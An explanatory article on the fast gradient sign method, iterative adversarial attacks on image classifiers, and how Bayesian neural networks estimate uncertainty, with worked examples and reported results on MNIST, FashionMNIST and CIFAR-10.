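# The fast gradient sign method and the vulnerability of Bayesian neural networks to adversarial examples

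## Classifiers, adversarial examples and the idea of rejecting doubtful inputs

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) alters an input to a neural network, usually an image, to make the network misclassify it. It changes every pixel by the same small amount, up or down, in whichever direction increases the network's error. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) instead of a single value for each, so its predictions come with an estimate of their uncertainty. Around 2017, several research groups expected that estimate to rise on images altered by an attacker, which proved true for some attacks but badly wrong for others.

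### How an image classifier works

An image classifier takes a list of numbers and returns a probability for each class. The numbers are pixel brightnesses, usually rescaled from the range 0 to 255 to the range 0 to 1. Most experiments on this subject use three public collections of small images. MNIST (LeCun, Cortes and Burges, *The MNIST Database*) has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels in shades of grey, or 784 numbers. FashionMNIST, which *Fashion-MNIST* (Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf, 2017) introduced as a harder drop-in replacement for MNIST, has the same image size and split but shows ten kinds of clothing, shoes and bags. CIFAR-10 (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*) has 60,000 colour images in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers.

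The network passes this list through a series of layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and applies a simple nonlinear function. The last layer produces one score per class. These scores are the logits, and they can be any real numbers, negative ones included. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit $z_c$ and dividing by the total:

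$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The softmax function turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raising the first logit to 5 gives its class a probability of 0.98. Because the exponential grows so fast, modest additions to a logit can produce a near-certain prediction. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) warn against reading softmax outputs as confidence in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. When they fed random noise to an MNIST classifier, the probability of the predicted digit averaged 91 percent.

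Training needs a measure of how wrong a prediction is. For classifiers this is usually the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class $y$:

$$L = -\log p_y$$

The loss is 0.02 when the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.98, and 4.6 when that probability is 0.01. The training program computes the gradient of the loss, which is the list of rates at which the loss changes as each weight changes. It then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Backpropagation computes the gradient by starting from the loss and applying the chain rule backwards, one layer at a time.

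Holding the weights fixed and applying the chain rule back to the pixels gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written $\nabla_x L$. For an MNIST digit, this is a list of 784 numbers, each the rate at which the loss would rise if that one pixel became slightly brighter. Computing it takes about as much work as one step of training. The sign of each number shows which way to change that pixel to increase the loss, and FGSM uses only these signs.

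### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) discovered and named adversarial examples in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, and people were surprised that such small changes could fool the networks. Attacks on simpler learning systems are older. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a review by Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), mentions a case study on the spam filter SpamBayes.

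Szegedy and colleagues searched for the shortest change to an image that would make a network choose a given wrong class, while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. Solving this problem exactly is infeasible for a deep network, so they used a standard numerical optimiser that balances the length of the change against the loss for the wrong class. The method worked on every image they tried, for every network they studied. These networks included AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, which labelled a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich" after they were altered.

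On MNIST, adversarial changes with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel (on the 0 to 1 scale) reduced a network's accuracy to zero, while Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, heavy enough to make the digits hardly readable, left accuracy at 51 percent. The direction of a change matters far more than its size, and random sampling around an image will almost never find a harmful direction.

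Smith and Gal (2018) observe in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* that "adversarial example" has no precise definition, and that the most common one also requires the network to give its wrong answer a high score. A Bayesian network is useful because it might show uncertainty when it is wrong, and the high-score condition would exclude such cases. Here, a wrong answer is therefore enough to make an input adversarial, and the network's uncertainty is measured separately.

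The changes to the pixels, listed as $\eta$, usually count as "slight" if their max-norm is at most a chosen limit $\epsilon$, meaning that no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$ in either direction.

$$\|\eta\|_\infty = \max_i |\eta_i| \le \epsilon$$

The attacker looks for the $\eta$ within this limit that makes the loss as large as possible. Goodfellow and colleagues justify the limit by the precision of the data. An 8-bit image discards all detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not respond to smaller changes. In practice researchers allow much larger ones. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024), the most thorough test of Bayesian networks under attack, uses limits of 0.3 for MNIST, 0.1 for FashionMNIST and 8/255 (about 0.03) for CIFAR-10. These values are customary, partly because they are large enough to break standard networks completely.

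A change of 0.3 per pixel on MNIST is plainly visible. Goodfellow and colleagues defend a similar limit, 0.25, on the grounds that each MNIST pixel in effect records "ink" or "no ink" and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. But the limit applies to each pixel separately, so an attacker can change all 784 by the full amount at once. The typical change per pixel can then be up to five times what Szegedy and colleagues needed, and a network that fails at 0.3 may not have failed on an imperceptible change.

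How much the attacker knows also matters. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the architecture and weights, so they can compute the input gradient directly. For a Bayesian network, Feng and colleagues take white-box access to include drawing weight settings from the network's distribution. Few real attackers have such access, as Wiyatno and colleagues concede, but white-box attacks measure the worst case. In a transfer attack, an attacker without this access trains their own network, computes adversarial examples on it and submits them to the target.

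Transfer attacks work because different networks tend to fail on the same altered images. Szegedy and colleagues tested this by splitting the MNIST training set in half. They trained networks A and B, which had layers of different sizes, on one half, and network C, which had the same architecture as A, on the other. They then made adversarial examples for A and tried them on B and C. The table gives the share of altered test digits that B and C got wrong.

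| Change to the test digits | Errors of B (same half) | Errors of C (other half) |
|---|---|---|
| Made for A, typical size 0.06 | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise, size 0.06 | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Made for A, enlarged to size 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise, size 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Both networks had an error rate of about 2 percent on clean digits, so noise had almost no effect on them. Once enlarged, the examples made for A raised the error rate substantially, even for the network trained on none of A's images, and they had a much larger effect on the network trained on the same images as A.

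### Uncertainty as a reason to reject

Ordinary training produces one setting of the weights, although many others would have fitted the training images about as well. The Bayesian approach instead uses a probability distribution over weight settings. It starts from a prior, which is chosen before seeing any data, and gives more probability to the settings that better account for the training labels. The result is called the posterior. Each weight setting defines a complete network with its own class probabilities for a given image, and the Bayesian network's prediction is the average of those probabilities over the posterior, called the predictive mean. This average can't be computed exactly for a neural network, so in practice one draws several weight settings, runs the image through each network and averages the results. If five draws all give the digit 7 a probability of 0.99, the predictive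 mean for 7 is also 0.99. If three give 7 that probability and the other two give it to 2, the predictive mean for 7 drops to about 0.6, even though each network assigns 0.99 to a single digit.

Li and Gal (2017), in *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences*, aimed to test the hypothesis that some attacks produce images outside the image manifold, the thin region of pixel space that natural pictures occupy. Training data constrain a network's behaviour in that region but not elsewhere. Networks that agree on real digits should therefore give different predictions for an image outside it, so their average should spread over several classes and the system could decline to answer. Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017) reached the same idea in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, starting from the objection that class confidence alone doesn't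 fully capture uncertainty.

Smith and Gal saw little promise in measuring an input's distance from the training data directly. Distance in pixels is a poor guide to whether two pictures look alike, and models of the probability of whole images are hard to scale up to so many dimensions. The uncertainty of a Bayesian classifier would serve as a stand-in for the distance. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018) proves that a Bayesian network with perfect uncertainty of this kind, and with the right invariances built in, cannot have adversarial examples.

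The argument rests on two assumptions, either of which can be false. The first is that the altered image is far from the training data in the relevant sense, and Li and Gal note that attacks that minimise the change will keep it close. The second is that the plausible networks give different predictions for the image. The transfer results above give reason to doubt this second assumption, because A and B misclassified the same digits despite having different layers, and the networks in a posterior have even more in common, since they share an architecture and a training set. This evidence is only suggestive, because A and B were trained separately rather than drawn from a posterior, and both can misclassify a digit without choosing the same wrong class. It does mean, however, that disagreement between the networks has to be shown by experiment.

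Selective prediction is the standard rule for deciding when a classifier should answer. The system computes an uncertainty score for each input, gives its prediction if the score is at or below a threshold, and otherwise rejects the input, perhaps passing it to a person. Lowering the threshold rejects more inputs, and the test is whether accuracy on the remaining ones rises. For example, if a test set is half clean images, all classified correctly, and half adversarial images, all classified wrongly, accuracy is 50 percent with nothing rejected. Rejecting the half with the higher scores raises accuracy to 100 percent if those are the adversarial images, but lowers it to zero if they are the clean ones.

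Many papers report a different summary, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) defines it for inputs from outside the training distribution, and the same definition works for attacked inputs. A detector flags every input whose uncertainty is at or above a threshold $t$. The true positive rate is the share of attacked inputs it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs it flags. Plotting the first rate against the second for every possible $t$ gives the curve, and the AUROC is the area under it. Hendrycks and Gimpel give a more intuitive reading, in which the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked input has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen clean one. For example, if three clean images score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 and three attacked images score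 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9, the attacked image scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. A perfect detector gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5. A value well below 0.5 means that attacked inputs tend to get lower uncertainty scores than clean ones.

AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the inputs, so a score can separate the two groups well even if it is misleading as a probability. The MNIST classifier gave its predictions on noise a probability of 91 percent, but it gave its predictions on real digits higher probabilities still, and Hendrycks and Gimpel could tell the noise from the digits with an AUROC of 0.90. However, AUROC overstates how useful a detector is when attacks are rare. If one image in a thousand is attacked, a threshold that catches 90 percent of attacks and wrongly flags 5 percent of clean images would raise more than fifty false alarms for every attack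 it caught.

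## How the fast gradient sign method builds a perturbation

The optimiser that Szegedy and colleagues used to find adversarial examples needs many passes through the network for every image. FGSM finds a damaging change $\eta$ within the limit $\epsilon$ with less computation by replacing the loss with a linear approximation, for which the best change has a simple formula.

### From the gradient to its sign

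Write $g_i$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to pixel $i$. For small changes, the loss at the altered image is roughly the original loss plus each pixel's change multiplied by its gradient:

$$L(x+\eta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\eta_i$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\eta$, so only the sum matters. Each pixel appears in one term of the sum, and the limit $|\eta_i| \le \epsilon$ applies to each pixel separately, so the attacker can choose every $\eta_i$ without regard to the others. If $g_i$ is positive, the best choice is $+\epsilon$. If it is negative, the best choice is $-\epsilon$. This gives the formula of Goodfellow and colleagues:

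$$\eta = \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$$

The approximate loss then rises by $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$, and no other change within the limit raises it more. A pixel with a gradient of 0.001 changes by the same amount as one with a gradient of 10, because the max-norm limit applies to each pixel separately, so changing one pixel less doesn't allow a larger change to another. If the limit were on the Euclidean length of the change, the best step would be along the gradient itself, with larger changes to the more sensitive pixels. Wiyatno and colleagues list that variant as the fast gradient value method.

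As a procedure, FGSM has five steps:

1. Run the image $x$ through the network and compute the loss for its correct class $y$.
2. Backpropagate the loss to the pixels to get $\nabla_x L$.
3. Replace each entry of the gradient by its sign: $+1$, $-1$ or, for a gradient of exactly zero, 0.
4. Multiply the signs by $\epsilon$ and add them to the image.
5. Clip the result to the valid range, so that values below 0 become 0 and values above 1 become 1.

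Computing the perturbation takes one forward and one backward pass. The formula omits the step that clips pixels to their valid range, and this clipping can weaken the attack considerably on MNIST. Most pixels in a digit image are black background with a value of 0, so clipping undoes any negative change to them. The method also does not guarantee a misclassification, because the loss can increase without changing the predicted class.

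In the targeted variant the attacker picks a wrong class $t$ and lowers the loss for that class, so the sign in front of $\epsilon$ is negative:

$$x' = x - \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, t))$$

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) set $t$ to the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. They attacked a classifier for ImageNet, a large photo collection with 1,000 classes, where an untargeted attack may only make the network mistake one breed of sled dog for another. For untargeted attacks, the same three authors recommend in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) computing the gradient for the class that the network predicts instead of the true class, because a network trained on FGSM examples can otherwise learn to infer the true class from the perturbation.

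### A worked example with three features

Logistic regression classifies an input $x$ as $+1$ or $-1$ using a single logit $z = w \cdot x + b$. It gives class $+1$ the probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$, so it predicts $+1$ whenever $z$ is positive. For example, if the weights are $w = (2, -1, 0.5)$ and $b = 0$, the input $x = (0.4, 0.3, 0.2)$ has a logit of $0.8 - 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.6$, and the model gives class $+1$ a probability of 0.65. The true class of $x$ is $+1$, so the prediction is correct.

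For the true class $+1$ the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-z})$. Its gradient with respect to the input is $-(1 - 0.65)\,w$, which points against the weights. With $\epsilon = 0.25$, FGSM makes these changes:

| Feature | Weight | Original value | Gradient of the loss | Change | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.40 | −0.71 | −0.25 | 0.15 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.30 | 0.35 | +0.25 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.20 | −0.18 | −0.25 | −0.05 |

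The new logit is $0.3 - 0.55 - 0.025 = -0.275$. The probability of class $+1$ drops to 0.43, so the prediction flips. If the features are pixel brightnesses, clipping raises the third value from −0.05 to 0. The logit is then −0.25, and the prediction still flips.

The straight-line approximation is slightly off even in this example, predicting that the loss will rise from 0.44 to 0.75 when it actually rises to 0.84. But the choice of $\eta$ is exactly right, because $z$ is a linear function of the input and the method therefore finds the change that lowers $z$ the most. The loss depends on the input only through $z$ and always rises as $z$ falls, so the same change also raises the loss the most. With more than two classes, the choice is no longer exact, because the gradient mixes the weights of all the classes, and usually no single change can lower the correct class's score as much as possible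 while also raising every wrong class's score as much as possible.

The logit moved by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, $0.25 \times 3.5 = 0.875$. In general, if there are $n$ features and the absolute weights average $m$, the shift is

$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon\, m\, n$$

The shift grows in proportion to the number of pixels, even though the limit on each pixel stays the same. For a 784-pixel digit, weights averaging 0.05 in size and an $\epsilon$ of 0.25 give a shift of 9.8, enough to reduce a probability from 0.99 to less than 0.01. If every pixel instead moves up or down by 0.25 at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift grows only with the square root of $n$, to about 0.35 here.

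Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on a logistic regression model that classifies handwritten digits as 3s or 7s. Its error rate was 1.6 percent on clean digits and 99 percent on digits perturbed with $\epsilon = 0.25$. Since the signs of the gradient depend only on the weights and the true class, every 3 received the same perturbation before clipping, and every 7 received its negative.

### The 2014 results and the linearity claim

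Deep networks are not linear, so Goodfellow and colleagues had to test experimentally whether one step would fool them. They mostly used maxout networks, in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions.

| Model | Images | $\epsilon$ | Error rate | Average confidence in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression (no hidden layers) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
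| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The deeper MNIST model misclassified slightly fewer adversarial examples than softmax regression, but it was far more confident in its errors. The CIFAR-10 limit applies to preprocessed data with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it is not comparable with later limits on raw pixels, such as 8/255. On ImageNet, a change of 0.007 per pixel, about the value of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image, made the classifier GoogLeNet label a panda as a gibbon.

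Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. Engineers choose units that behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train, and the arithmetic of the three-feature example then carries over to them. Before 2014, the usual guess was that adversarial examples come from the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Szegedy and colleagues had compared them to the rational numbers, which are vanishingly rare among the real numbers yet lie arbitrarily close to every one of them. Two observations support the linear explanation. First, a method derived from a linear approximation fooled a wide variety of models. The exception was radial basis function networks, which are much less linear and had very low confidence in their errors. Second, when Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of a digit progressively further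 along the FGSM direction, the logits of a maxout network changed in nearly straight segments, and its predictions were wrong over long stretches. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, wrote that the hypothesis "appears to be true".

In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) prove that a single step along the gradient (not its sign) reverses the prediction with high probability in a two-layer network with random weights and $d$ inputs. A typical input in their setting has length $\sqrt{d}$, and the gradient hardly changes within distances much smaller than that. Because the output is only about 1 in size, a short step is enough to reverse it. The step's length is about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the input's, up to a constant factor, and $1/\sqrt{d}$ is $1/28$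 for 784 inputs. The theorem covers untrained networks, and the paper notes that one-step attacks do not fool every trained one.

*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) disputes the argument from dimension. The attacker's shift grows with the number of pixels, but so does the ordinary activation $w \cdot x$, and the attack's success depends on the ratio between them. Tanay and Griffin enlarged the 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, trained a linear classifier on each version, and measured how large a change would make it fail on 99 percent of the digits. The typical change per pixel was about 0.16 for both versions, even though the larger images had about fifty times as many pixels. They also built a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Images in one class have a black right half, images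 in the other have a white right half, and the left half is noise in both. The classifier learns to ignore the noise, so an attacker has to turn the right half grey to change the prediction, and a person would then be unsure of the class too.

This refutes the claim that linearity and high dimension are always enough, but not the weaker claim that they are sometimes enough. Enlarging a picture copies information into neighbouring pixels, so the terms of $w \cdot x$ reinforce one another just as the attacker's terms do. In the random networks of Bubeck and colleagues, the weights are unrelated to the input, so the terms of $w \cdot x$ mostly cancel while the attacker's all have the same sign. Extra dimensions do help the attacker in these networks. The 2014 argument did not settle the empirical question of which case a trained network resembles. Tanay and Griffin propose that adversarial examples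 arise when the boundary between two classes tilts until it lies close to the data. Tilting the boundary along directions in which the training images barely vary need not reduce accuracy.

A further difficulty is that making a network's loss more linear can make the network harder to attack. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, define a number $\gamma$ as the largest gap, anywhere within the limit, between the true loss and its straight-line approximation. For every allowed change,

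$$|L(x+\eta) - L(x)| \le |\eta \cdot \nabla_x L| + \gamma$$

The first term on the right measures how steep the loss is, and the second measures how curved it is. One network trained with a penalty on both terms kept 52.8 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attack tested at 8/255, while ordinary training gives about zero. A linear loss is therefore harmless if it is also nearly flat. FGSM succeeds against ordinary networks because their loss is steep as well as fairly linear, and linearity doesn't explain the steepness.

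Later explanations mostly address why networks respond so strongly to patterns that people don't notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute this to the data. Images contain faint patterns that predict the class, and training rewards a network for using them, even though a small perturbation can reverse them. To test this, they altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to another class $t$, and then relabelled it as $t$. The new training set looks entirely mislabelled to a person, but a new network trained on it classified ordinary test images with good accuracy, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that are useful on real images. They do not exclude other causes, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the name "adversarial bugs" for examples that instead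 exploit blind spots of one particular set of weights.

A second group of explanations concerns the network's internal workings. Networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition, so the directions for different features overlap and activating one partly activates others. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, varied the overlap in toy models that store up to 100 features in 20 hidden units, and found that more superposition generally made the models more vulnerable. They could not vary it in a real image classifier. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, calculated the most damaging perturbation for small linear networks from the overlaps alone. The perturbations that an actual attack found had a cosine similarity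 of 0.92 to 0.97 with the calculated ones, where 1 means the same direction. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues regard superposition as sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose a geometric explanation, that the set of inputs a network confidently assigns to a class is so large that every image lies close to it.

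These accounts are largely compatible with one another and with a modest version of the 2014 claim. Local linearity explains why one gradient is enough to find a harmful direction, and the later work offers possible explanations for why such directions exist. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, still describes the origin of adversarial examples as an open area of research.

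### Repeating the step

The gradient at the original image describes the loss accurately only near that image. Suppose the loss rises until a pixel has brightened by 0.1 and then falls. With $\epsilon = 0.3$, FGSM brightens the pixel by the full 0.3 and overshoots the peak. An attacker who takes steps of 0.01 and recomputes the gradient after each one will stop near 0.1. The gradient for one pixel also changes as the other pixels change, so the best direction at the start may be wrong later.

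Kurakin and colleagues introduced the repeated version as the basic iterative method. It starts from $x^0 = x$ and applies

$$x^{k+1} = \text{Clip}\left(x^k + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^k, y))\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. The clipping returns every pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value and to the valid range. On the 0 to 255 scale they used steps of 1, and 20 of them for a limit of 16.

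*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* reports results for single-step and repeated-step attacks on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier with about 78 percent accuracy on clean images. The table shows the classifier's accuracy under these attacks after ordinary training, with perturbation limits given on the 0 to 255 pixel scale.

| Attack | Limit 2 | Limit 4 | Limit 8 | Limit 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
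| One step towards the least likely class | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Repeated steps towards the least likely class | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Repeated steps away from the true class | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |

Raising the perturbation limit above 4 did not make the single-step attack stronger, as expected if the straight-line approximation was already inaccurate at that distance. Repeated steps towards the same target removed nearly all the remaining accuracy. Repeated steps without a target reduced accuracy much less, so an iterative attack is not necessarily strong.

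*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made standard a form of projected gradient descent (PGD) that differs mainly in starting from a random point within the limit. The attacker can run it from several such points and keep the result that is worst for the network. "Projected" means that each step is brought back into the allowed range, which under a max-norm limit is the same pixel-by-pixel clipping. The paper's MNIST attack took 40 steps of 0.01 with a limit of 0.3.

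To see whether PGD was missing much worse examples, they restarted it 100,000 times around each of several images. The runs ended at widely separated points, but with very similar losses. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients will do much better than PGD. Some of the perturbations pointed against the gradient at the original image, so the approximation behind FGSM would have predicted that they lower the loss.

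When the perturbation limit is small, the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM to be nearly as effective as PGD. Even at a limit of 0.3, a single FGSM step cut the accuracy of an ordinary MNIST network from 99.2 to 6.4 percent. The gap between the two attacks is wider on networks trained to resist attack. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 56.1 percent accuracy under FGSM but 45.8 percent under 20 steps of PGD. Their MNIST network kept 95.6 percent under FGSM and 89.3 percent under PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts.

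Some networks resist FGSM only because their loss is so curved that the gradient at the original image is misleading. Adversarial examples still exist near the image, but a one-step attack doesn't find them. Researchers call this gradient masking or gradient obfuscation. Qin and colleagues measured the curvature in CIFAR-10 networks trained against PGD with different numbers of steps. The gap $\gamma$ was around 10 after training against one or two steps, and around 0.1 after training against four or more. Another sign of gradient masking is that a random push before the gradient step makes the attack stronger, which should not happen if the original gradient is reliable. Wiyatno and colleagues describe an experiment on an Inception v3 trained with FGSM examples in which one random push and one gradient step beat two gradient steps. High accuracy under FGSM is therefore weak evidence that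 a network is robust, although low accuracy shows conclusively that it is not.

### Present uses

FGSM is still used as a quick check of robustness and as a way to produce altered training images with little computation. Chowdhury (2025) uses it for both in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, it lowered the test accuracy of his networks from 78.2 to 49.3 percent on CIFAR-10, from 86.2 to 65.9 percent on MNIST and from 87.3 to 60.5 percent on FashionMNIST. He then retrained the networks on a mixture of clean and altered images. An ordinary convolutional network classifies about 99 percent of clean MNIST digits correctly, so his MNIST network was poor even before the attack, and these figures are weak evidence of how FGSM would affect well-trained models.

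Researchers now mostly measure robustness with iterative attacks. Stevinson and colleagues, for example, run PGD with 50 steps and five restarts. Gorton and Lewis use a one-step attack in their toy models, but they limit the perturbation's Euclidean length, so the step follows the gradient rather than its sign. Mądry and colleagues warned in 2017 against evaluating robustness with FGSM alone. They cite a paper that reported 70 percent accuracy at $\epsilon = 0.7$, even though an attacker who can change each pixel by 0.5 can turn every image the same uniform grey.

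## How Bayesian neural networks estimate their uncertainty

A Bayesian neural network's predictions and uncertainty scores depend on the posterior, the distribution over weights after training. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a network of useful size, so every practical method draws weights from an approximation. These approximations differ a good deal, and a poor one makes the uncertainty scores unreliable.

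### Why the exact posterior is out of reach

Bayes' rule gives the posterior probability of a weight setting $w$ after seeing training data $D$:

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}$$

The numerator is easy to compute for any one setting of the weights. The prior $p(w)$ is a chosen formula, and one pass through the training set gives $p(D \mid w)$, the probability that the network with those weights assigns to the training labels. The denominator is hard to compute. It is the integral of the numerator over every possible weight setting, and no formula for it exists because the weights act through layers of nonlinear functions. Brute force is also infeasible, since trying ten values for each weight of a tiny network with 1,000 weights would mean evaluating $10^{1000}$ networks. The predictive mean is an integral over the same space, so it is just as hard to compute.

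The posterior also has an awkward shape, with many separate peaks. Swapping two units in the same hidden layer, together with their weights, leaves the network's output unchanged, so every good weight setting has many exact duplicates elsewhere in weight space.

All the methods below avoid computing the denominator. It is the same for every $w$, so it cancels in the ratio of the posterior densities of two weight settings and drops out of the gradient of $\log p(w \mid D)$. Each method produces a set of weight settings, and the average of their predictions approximates the predictive mean.

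### From weight draws to an uncertainty score

The usual score is the entropy of the predictive mean. For class probabilities $p_c$ the entropy is $H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is 0 when one class has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum when the probabilities are equal: 0.693 for two classes and 2.303 for ten. Feng and colleagues use the standard way of splitting this total in two:

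$$\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}_w[p(y \mid x, w)]\big)}_{\text{total uncertainty}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w\big[H(p(y \mid x, w))\big]}_{\text{expected data uncertainty}} + \underbrace{I(y; w)}_{\text{epistemic uncertainty}}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_w$ is the average over weight draws. Expected data uncertainty is the average uncertainty of the individual networks' predictions. Epistemic uncertainty is the mutual information between the label and the weights, which measures how much one would learn about the predicted label by finding out which weights were used. If all the networks make the same prediction, one would learn nothing, so epistemic uncertainty is zero.

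With two classes and two weight draws, three cases show how the split behaves:

| Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Predictive mean | Total | Expected data | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.01, 0.99) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.99, 0.01) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

The top row might be a smudged digit that could be a 1 or a 7, with both networks dividing their probability between the two classes. In the middle row, each network is nearly certain, but of a different class. Total uncertainty is the same in these two rows, and only the epistemic part differs. In the bottom row, both networks are confident and agree, so the input looks safe on every measure. The calculation doesn't use the true class, so if the true class is the second one, both networks are wrong but the scores don't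 change, and a system that rejects uncertain inputs will accept this one. An attack that makes all the sampled networks confidently predict the same wrong class produces this case.

The epistemic part also measures disagreement only among the networks that the method draws. If an approximate method draws networks that are too alike, the score will be low even where networks drawn from the true posterior would disagree a lot.

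### Bayes by Backprop

*Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) replaces the posterior with a distribution $q(w)$ that is simple enough to sample from. Each weight independently follows its own Gaussian, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The paper calls this method Bayes by Backprop. Other papers call it mean-field variational inference or parameter-space variational inference (PSVI).

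Variational inference turns the search for a posterior into an optimisation problem. It looks for the $q$ with the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the posterior, which is the average of $\log(q/p)$ over draws from $q$ and equals zero only when the two distributions match. Substituting Bayes' rule gives

$$\text{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(w \mid D)\big) = \text{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(w)\big) - \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(D \mid w)] + \log p(D)$$

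The last term contains the impossible integral, but it doesn't depend on $q$, so the optimiser can ignore it. Minimising the rest is the same as maximising

$$\mathcal{F}(q) = \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(D \mid w)] - \text{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(w)\big)$$

The training objective is the fit to the training labels minus the divergence from the prior. The fit term alone would be highest at the best single weight setting, with every spread $\sigma$ close to zero. The divergence term prevents this because it grows without limit as any $\sigma$ approaches zero.

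Gradient descent needs to know how $\mathcal{F}$ changes with each $\mu$ and $\sigma$, but there is a random draw between these numbers and the network's output. The solution, known as reparameterisation, is to draw the randomness separately and make the weight an ordinary function of it:

$$w = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

A training step then goes as follows:

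1. Draw one $\varepsilon$ for each weight and compute $w$.
2. Run a batch of training images through the network with these weights and compute the cost, $-\mathcal{F}$.
3. Backpropagate to $w$ as in ordinary training.
4. Pass each gradient to $\mu$ unchanged and to $\sigma$ multiplied by $\varepsilon$, add the terms that come directly from the divergence, and update both.

For example, suppose $\mu = 0.5$, $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = -1.2$, so the weight is 0.38. If the gradient of the cost with respect to that weight is 2, then the gradient is 2 for $\mu$ and −2.4 for $\sigma$. Without the divergence terms, the update would lower $\mu$ and raise $\sigma$.

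Training produces two numbers per weight instead of one, and one can draw any number of networks from them. Blundell and colleagues matched the accuracy of dropout on MNIST this way. A limitation of the method is that it treats the weights as independent, since recording how every pair varies together would take about half a trillion numbers for a network with a million weights.

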